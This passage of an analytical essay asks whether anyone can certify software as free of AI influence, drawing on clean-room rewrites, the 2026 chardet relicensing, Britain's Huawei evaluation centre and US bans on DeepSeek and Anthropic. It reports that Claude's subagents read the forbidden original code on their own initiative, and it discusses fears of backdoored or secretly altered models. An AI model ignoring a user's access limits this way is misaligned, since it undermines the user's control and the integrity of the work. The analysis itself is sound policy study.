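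These safeguards work best when a decision has a right answer. The choice of rounding rule has none, so it is more like the opinion questions than arithmetic. The same is true of many choices of library, default setting or constant. The opinion experiments probably apply best to such choices, but none of the experiments tested this directly.

Even with a reliable average, a certifier would know little about any one designer. Suppose that an AI raised the number of designers who round halves to the nearest even number from 35 in 100 to 45 in 100, the same change that Jakesch and colleagues measured for opinions of social media. At least 10 of those 45 would have chosen differently without the AI, and possibly all 45 would have, because the AI may also have pushed some designers the other way. The finished code wouldn't show which designers they were.

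### Clean-room procedure

The software industry already has a way to document what people did and didn't see. Suppose a company wants to sell a calculator that behaves exactly like a competitor's. One team studies the competitor's program and writes a specification, with entries such as "rounding 2.5 gives 2". A second team, which has never seen the competitor's code, writes a new program from the specification alone. The company records what each person saw.

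This clean-room procedure is meant to avoid infringing copyright, which protects the way a program is written but not the ideas behind it. Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer copying if the accused company had access to the original and the two programs are substantially similar. Similarity alone isn't enough, because two programmers given the same task may write similar code independently.

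A dispute between Intel and the Japanese company NEC tested the procedure in the 1980s. The companies had once been partners in a broad licensing agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. Intel accused NEC of copying the microcode in its 8086 and 8088 processors. In the US District Court's *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp* (1986), the first judge found that NEC had access to Intel's microcode, so NEC needed another explanation for the similarities.

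An engineer who had seen neither Intel's nor NEC's microcode wrote a new version for the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences. If someone who can't have copied the original writes much the same code, the similarities may come from the hardware. The new version therefore served as a control, like the group without AI help in an experiment.

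Another judge, William Gray, decided the case in 1989 (*NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, US District Court). He ruled that copyright can protect microcode, but that NEC hadn't infringed Intel's copyright. Smarter MSP, a trade blog, says the court treated the clean-room version as persuasive evidence for NEC.

A company can also lose this protection through one improper exposure. *Comparison of Atari and Sega as to Copyright Infringement by Reverse Engineering* (Tener, 1993) summarises a 1992 appeal in which Atari had taken apart Nintendo's program to study it. The court would otherwise have allowed this, but Atari had also illicitly obtained a copy of the source code, and that copy "taints" the rest of the work.

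### ReactOS

It is much harder to establish afterwards what people saw. ReactOS is a free operating system that aims to run Windows programs and drivers. Feller's *ReactOS suspends development for source code review* reports that its developers stopped work on 27 January 2006 because of concerns that Windows code had found its way into the project. They planned to review about three million lines.

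The problem arose partly because developers in different countries understood "reverse engineering" differently. ReactOS explained in its announcement that the American clean-room standard requires one person to study the original and another to write the replacement, while some other countries let the same person do both. The project adopted the American standard and decided to rewrite any code that its developers hadn't produced that way.

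The auditors then had to recognise such code. One proposal was to flag functions that had no documentation or tests, and functions with many "goto" commands, which jump to another part of the program. Code translated from machine instructions often contains many of them. Hawkins (2006) objected that neither sign was direct evidence, because a developer might have written tests without submitting them, and Hawkins often used "goto" for good reasons. A certifier who looked for signs of AI influence in a programmer's style would face the same objection.

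An audit also could not remove what developers had learned. Alex Ionescu had rewritten large parts of the ReactOS kernel, and in *A New Direction* he credits this ability partly to having extensively reverse engineered the Windows kernel and to reading books about how it works. Either source of knowledge could have led to the same line of code.

The audit also did not convince everyone outside the project. In a March 2007 email exchange quoted by Carl-Daniel (2007), a developer said that Wine, a related project, wouldn't accept code that might come from ReactOS until an independent organisation had audited it.

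### The rewriting of chardet

A dispute in 2026 produced a far better record of exposure, partly because the programmer was an AI. Chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text, has more than 130 million downloads a month. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. In early March 2026 Dan Blanchard, its maintainer since 2012, released version 7.0.0 under the much more permissive MIT licence, after rewriting the library with Claude in five days.

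Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, because the people responsible had "ample exposure to the originally licensed code". Blanchard replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself". Corbet (2026) quotes both in *The relicensing of chardet*.

In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard started from an empty folder and told Claude not to look at the old code. Blanchard later went through the session transcripts and listed each time Claude had read that code. Blanchard calls the process only "an approximation" of a clean room.

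| What Claude had seen | How | What Blanchard says it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of chardet, in its training data | Before the project | Detailed but imperfect knowledge of the old design |
| A file that sorts encodings by era | Blanchard told it to fetch the file | The same classifications |
| Two files used to prepare training data | Blanchard told it to read them | Tables of languages and character substitutions |
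| A file that lists the old functions | It read the file while preparing a speed comparison | Names and types of parameters |
| The main detector file, 567 lines | Its subagents read the file on their own initiative | Settings needed for compatibility |

On the first day, Claude's subagents (helper programs that carry out parts of a task) tried to open the old code, and Blanchard refused permission. They read the main detector file two days after Claude had finished the new detection engine. The log therefore shows that an instruction not to look was not enough.

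Influence from the training data is harder to rule out. When Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old library from memory, it reproduced much of the design but left out several components and got a formula wrong. No access log could show whether this knowledge affected a particular line. Blanchard also knew the old code well, so both the specification and the new code were written with prior knowledge of the library.

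The finished code looks very different from the previous version. Using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout, Blanchard measured an average similarity of 0.04% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, while most earlier pairs of consecutive versions scored above 80%. Richard Fontana, who helped write version 3 of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in the new one.

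Corbet gives a reason not to rely on similarity scores alone. If an AI translated chardet into Lisp, the score would be very low, but most people would still say the new version came from the old one. The legal question remains unsettled.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A clean room keeps out one known text, and only during the project. A chatbot gives each user a different answer, so a similarity test has no single original to compare an engineer's work with. The chatbot's advice can also reach the engineer indirectly, through a search result, a course or a colleague who doesn't mention its source.

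It would also be hard to find an unexposed team. Only one of the 159 developers in Jost and colleagues' trial said they did not commonly use any AI tools. Keeping people away from AI for a single task was difficult too. The researchers excluded seven of the 60 developers who completed the task in the group without AI because they had used it anyway. The exclusions relied on developers' own reports, so others may have used it too.

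The biggest difference is that a clean room deliberately lets ideas through. The specification requires the second team to round 2.5 to 2 because the original does, and copyright law allows this. For a certifier worried about a hostile AI, however, the choice of rounding rule may be the kind of influence that matters. If the AI had advised the people who wrote the specification, a team could follow the procedure perfectly and still build everything the AI had recommended. The calculator would then fail the strict test of non-interference.

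The comparison works better for an AI that few people have used. If a laboratory has kept an untrusted model on its own computers and logged every conversation, it can identify who has seen the model's output and assign other people to a sensitive project. It would still have to stop the first group from passing on the model's ideas to the second, and check whether its other models had learned from the untrusted one.

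### Whether exposure is worth recording

Blanchard's log is a good argument for keeping records. Much of the debate rested on guesses about how the rewrite had happened until he published the log, which let people argue about particular files and dates. A company could likewise keep its engineers' conversations with AI in case it later had to re-examine their decisions.

A record is more useful if it begins before the AI gives any advice. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the 2026 opinion experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine". In the second of those experiments, the researchers had recorded each person's opinion weeks earlier, so they could track how it changed. An engineer's dated note could show which rounding rule they preferred before a conversation with an AI. It couldn't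 show whether an earlier conversation had shaped that preference, and a later change of mind might have a cause other than the AI.

Another approach, following Fontana's argument about chardet, is to judge only the finished product. This can work well for known flaws. In Mousavi and colleagues' trial, two reviewers independently checked the developers' code against a list of known mistakes and agreed almost every time. They didn't need to know what the developers had been thinking. But such a list doesn't cover a choice between two acceptable options.

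The argument that indirect influence can't be bounded is strongest for people who have worked alongside AI for years. To measure influence, researchers need unaffected examples for comparison, and these are becoming scarce. Yakura and colleagues could use speech from before November 2022 as a baseline, and they limited their main analysis to the following 18 months, when one company's models dominated. They say that it has since become harder to attribute changes in speech to a particular model, and that human language is no longer independent of AI.

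That argument rules out promising that an engineer's judgement is free of AI influence. A narrower statement can still be true, such as that five named people had no access to a particular model while they designed the calculator. Access logs and supervision can support that statement, but it covers exposure only during the design work, and the five people may have picked up the model's ideas before the project began.

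## What official certifiers have been able to sign

Governments already demand signed assurances about suppliers they distrust. Britain spent a decade examining equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, and published its level of confidence every year. The United States has mostly banned named products and asked contractors to promise that they don't use them. Its bans now include AI models.

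### Huawei's source code in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it under an agreement with the British government intended to reduce the risk of using Huawei equipment in phone and broadband networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the government's side and decided which products HCSEC examined.

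The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code, which few customers of a closed-source supplier can do. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei approved the building to hold all of its source code, and British government security teams checked the building separately. Permanent staff needed the same clearance as officials with frequent, uncontrolled access to classified information. Clearance usually took about six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. In 2018 one recruit failed the vetting and had to leave.

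The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) lists 30 reports from that year: 24 on single products, five on operators' networks and one on software quality. The centre had evaluated 42 products in 2019, before the pandemic kept staff out of the secure building for part of 2020.

Because Huawei owned the centre, the accountants Ernst & Young audited its independence every year. For 2019, they found that Huawei had received three reports before the NCSC or the network operators did. All three were about problems the centre rated as low impact. The auditors didn't judge the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed. An oversight board then reported to the government's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair.

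### Matching the source code to the networks

The centre could learn little about Britain's networks from reviewing source code if operators were running software built from different code. It therefore tried to show "binary equivalence", meaning that a product built from the source code held in Banbury was equivalent to the binary Huawei had released.

This is a looser test than a reproducible build because the two binaries don't have to be identical. The NCSC expected any differences to be easy to explain, so someone had to look at each difference and accept the explanation. Even so, it took more than eight years to get beyond a single product.

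| Date | Progress on binary equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2011 | The first attempt fails because the centre has only part of the source code |
| December 2016 | Huawei promises the full source code and build environments |
| 2017 | The full source code for British products apparently starts to arrive |
| 2018 | The centre has verified one product, but no British operator can install that version |
| End of 2019 | The centre has verified eight product builds |
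| 2020 | Eight product builds meet the NCSC's expectations, and Huawei promises equivalence for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December |

It is unclear whether the eight builds in 2020 were the same as those in 2019.

The 2011 attempt failed because nobody could build the complete product from the code Huawei had sent to Banbury. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British operators had bought.

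Once Huawei had agreed to send everything, the main obstacle was its build process. Huawei chose four products for a pilot, which succeeded for only one, a piece of broadband equipment. The verified version of that product depended on other software versions that British networks didn't have. Huawei delivered binaries for the other three products during 2018, but the centre hadn't finished checking any of them by the end of the year.

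The NCSC asked the centre to find out why repeatable builds were so difficult. The virtual machines used for building still contained source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and gave different results from the same input. Components with the same version number could have significantly different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected its findings.

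At the end of 2018, eight years after the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre still couldn't be confident that the source code HCSEC reviewed was the code running in British networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board questioned whether the equivalence programme, which was meant to show that the two matched, was worth continuing unless Huawei first rebuilt its process from scratch.

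Results improved in 2019, but the NCSC considered the eight verified builds a special project for Britain. Huawei's ordinary build process still didn't produce equivalent binaries, so the NCSC had no confidence that the improvement would last. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one because a match for one version wouldn't have shown that the others matched.

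Besides a match between source and binary, the NCSC expected Huawei's records to link "both code and coders" to each binary, so that investigators could trace a fault to its cause. A certificate about AI authorship would need much the same record. Huawei couldn't reliably provide one even for its own employees, although the NCSC had been asking the company since 2010 to control its development records better.

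### Limited assurance

In both 2019 and 2020, the oversight board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. The board judged how well the NCSC and the operators could handle the equipment's problems, and it never concluded that the equipment was free of harmful code.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's main reason was poor engineering. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, including default passwords and missing checks on the length of incoming data. In 2019 it found critical flaws in broadband equipment that users could reach from outside. Huawei fixed them on time but added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The board said this showed "a complete lack of security awareness".

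The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because the centre had found so many defects that Britain understood them fairly well. The NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair in an emergency. This reasoning didn't apply to products the centre had not yet examined, which the NCSC thought were highly likely to have new problems.

The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference caused the defects. It described them as failures of basic competence that many kinds of attackers could exploit. This judgement covers only the defects that the centre found, so it doesn't rule out a better-hidden, deliberate one. No one could reach it from the code alone, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake. The NCSC had concluded in 2018 that some developers might be hiding bad coding practices instead of correcting them, but it still blamed poor engineering.

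After the US restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, the company began replacing American components in its products, and the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to reach the same level of confidence. When the US tightened its rules in 2020, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because it doubted that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

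In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported good progress on specific problems, including binary equivalence, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. By then HCSEC had been working for ten years, with a cooperative supplier and staff whom the NCSC considered world-class. A certifier looking for AI influence would often have fewer advantages, because the suspect code could come from any programmer at any supplier.

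### Section 889 and "reasonable inquiry"

The US Congress banned Huawei from government work. The ban, Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, covers equipment and services from Huawei, ZTE (another Chinese telecoms company) and three makers of radios and cameras. Since August 2019, federal agencies have not been allowed to buy systems in which this equipment is a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they have also not been allowed to sign contracts with companies that use such systems, even if the companies use them only for private customers.

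Bidders must make a "reasonable inquiry" and then state whether they use the banned equipment. The procurement rules define this inquiry as a search for information the company already has about who made or supplied its equipment. The company doesn't need to audit itself or hire an outside auditor. If it discovers banned equipment during the contract, it must report this within one business day.

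A company that signs therefore states that it checked the information it had and found nothing. This standard works reasonably well for network equipment, which usually has the maker's name on the case and an invoice on file, but less well for cameras made by one company and sold under another's brand.

For AI-written code the same standard would be much weaker. If a buyer asked the calculator's manufacturer whether any AI had contributed to its program, the manufacturer could check its software subscriptions and its programmers' declarations. But many contributors to the Linux kernel left out the AI label even when the rules required it, and there is little reason to expect better records from a company that never asked for them. The manufacturer could truthfully sign that it had found no AI contribution even if AI had written most of the program.

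A stricter standard would make the statement more informative, but fewer companies could truthfully sign it. Section 889 avoids this problem by limiting the statement to what the company knows.

### Section 1532 and DeepSeek

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, extended this kind of ban to AI. Section 1532 requires the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the investment fund behind it. It also provides for excluding AI made by other developers with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Contractors may not use the banned AI on defence contracts, although the department can grant exceptions for purposes such as research.

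The ban covers less of a contractor's work than Section 889's does. A company that uses DeepSeek to answer private customers' questions can still sell to the department, as long as it keeps DeepSeek out of the defence work. The company therefore has to know which tools its staff used on each project.

The wording also matters for a certifier because it restricts what a contractor uses, and says nothing directly about who wrote the code that the contractor delivers. If the calculator's manufacturer won a defence contract, an ordinary reading of the ban would give these results:

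| What happened | Does the ban appear to cover it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek wrote the percent-key function during the contract | Yes |
| The programmer asked DeepSeek about rounding during the contract, then wrote the code by hand | Yes, though the calculator contains none of DeepSeek's text |
| DeepSeek wrote the function for a commercial version, two years before the contract | Not clearly |
| The calculator includes an open-source library that a stranger wrote with DeepSeek | Not clearly |
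| The programmer used another company's modified version of a DeepSeek model | Only if the modified version still counts as DeepSeek's |

A ban on use can therefore cover some indirect influence that no inspection of the code would detect, but miss some code that an AI wrote directly. To sign honestly, the manufacturer would need records of its programmers' AI use during the contract, but it might not need to know where older code came from.

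The last row is a practical problem because anyone can download DeepSeek's main models and change them. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a modified version of DeepSeek's R1. Other developers have trained models on DeepSeek's output, which can pass on some of its traits. A company could use such a model without seeing DeepSeek's name in the product.

In Section 1532, Congress left the details of a contractor's promise to the procurement rules. It had done the same in Section 889, where the phrase "reasonable inquiry" came from the rules rather than the act. A contract clause for Section 1532 would have to define how thoroughly a contractor must check for DeepSeek models and what counts as one.

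### The designation of Anthropic

DeepSeek is on the list because of its nationality and ownership. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used older laws against an American developer, Anthropic.

The department had previously trusted the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of cloud security approval for unclassified government data.

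The dispute began when the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Formal letters followed, designating the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws.

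On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. All current and future contracts with defence suppliers were also to include the restriction, and contractors faced demands to certify that they didn't use Claude in their defence work.

A four-page memorandum made the technical case that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic responded with evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before use by giving it realistic prompts and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. The government did not rebut this evidence, and conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other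 "black box" AI model.

The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to secretly change a model before delivery. Anthropic's evidence was weaker here, because its lack of access after delivery doesn't show what it put into the weights beforehand, and testers can try only a small share of the possible prompts. But the same is true of every other supplier of a large language model, so this isn't a technical reason to single out Anthropic.

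### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results so far conflict.

On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under Section 3252 was unlawful. Section 3252 is a military purchasing law concerning the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable reason to believe that the company would sabotage its model. Hegseth also had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the government's records didn't show that anyone had considered one. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, a senior official had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

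On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work.

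On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

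The judges were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, so they didn't need to establish whether Claude contained anything harmful. The appeals court accepted a reasonable fear as sufficient. That may be an appropriate standard for deciding whom to buy from, since a buyer can't wait for proof of sabotage, but it doesn't help a certifier who has to sign a statement about a particular piece of software. The Pentagon also made its designation without the kind of product-by-product examination that Huawei's equipment received in Banbury.

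### Whether code written by Claude counts

Contractors needed to know whether the bans covered software that Claude had already helped to write. Several trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on products containing Anthropic-assisted work. Some expected to have to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

Government lawyers told the court that Anthropic's designation under Section 3252 applied only where the company was a formal subcontractor on a defence project, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. They said contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The department could forbid that use too, they said, but would need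 to do so separately.

On this reading, Claude could have written every line of a weapon's software without violating the designation, as long as Anthropic wasn't a subcontractor. The contractor could truthfully certify compliance, and no one could tell from the certificate whether an AI had written the software. This reading is also much narrower than the ban Hegseth announced on 27 February, which forbade contractors to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

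These statements may not protect a contractor now, because they concerned Section 3252, and the designation that survived in court rests on Section 4713. In its petition to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) quoted the department's notice, which covers the use of the company's "products or services" in "covered procurements". The law defines these broadly enough to include software and services in which information technology is only incidental, whereas the rules for Section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. The broader definition makes it harder to argue that a coding assistant falls outside the ban, but it doesn't clearly cover code that the assistant wrote before March 2026.

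| Measure | What it restricts | Does AI-written code count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Use of equipment from Huawei and four other companies, anywhere in a contractor's business | It doesn't address AI | Fully in effect since August 2020 |
| Section 1532 | Use of DeepSeek and other covered AI in defence work | If a contractor used the AI during the contract; older code isn't clearly covered | Law since December 2025 |
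| Anthropic designation, Section 3252 | Anthropic as a supplier for national security systems | No, according to the government's lawyers | Ruled unlawful in August 2026 |
| Anthropic designation, Section 4713 | Anthropic's products and services in covered procurements | Unsettled | Upheld in September 2026; rehearing request undecided in late November |

None of these measures requires a contractor to trace indirect influence in general. A programmer who learned a technique from Claude in 2025 and used it from memory in a defence project in 2026 would not be using Claude in that project.

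Even a promise about current use takes some effort to verify. The contractor would need to check its subscriptions, the settings of its programming tools and its network logs, and get similar statements from subcontractors. It would also have to ask which models run inside other companies' products, since agencies and contractors often use Claude through another supplier's platform. The use of personal accounts would be hard to rule out, since some developers use AI even when told not to, as some did in Jost and colleagues' trial.

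### Chinese models in American products

A ban on a company's online service is easier to check than a ban on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A contractor that sends questions to Anthropic's or DeepSeek's own service has an account and probably a bill. If the contractor runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no record of its use, and the contractor may not have one either.

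On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies chose these models because they were cheap, performed well and were easy to adapt. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They consider the trend a security risk and recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want the US to develop more open models.

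Cursor, a coding tool from an American supplier, is the most important example for a certifier. A company that buys it would find an American name on the invoice, and a search like the one Section 889 requires might stop there. But the model the tool runs can change from day to day, so a Chinese model could have written some of the company's code.

The chairs warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. Britain's experience with Huawei makes this plausible. Besides complying with the 5G ban, operators had to deal with circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system. They and Huawei had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% during 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to do. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this progress "remarkable" in a pandemic, when engineers often had to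 visit the equipment in person.

The operators at least knew which boards were affected. A company can replace a language model much faster than a circuit board, sometimes by changing a setting, but the code the model has already written will stay in the company's products. To remove that code, the company would need a list of what the model wrote, and few companies have kept one. The recommendations as reported concern the models, so a contractor could comply with the ban by switching to an American one and still sell the old code.
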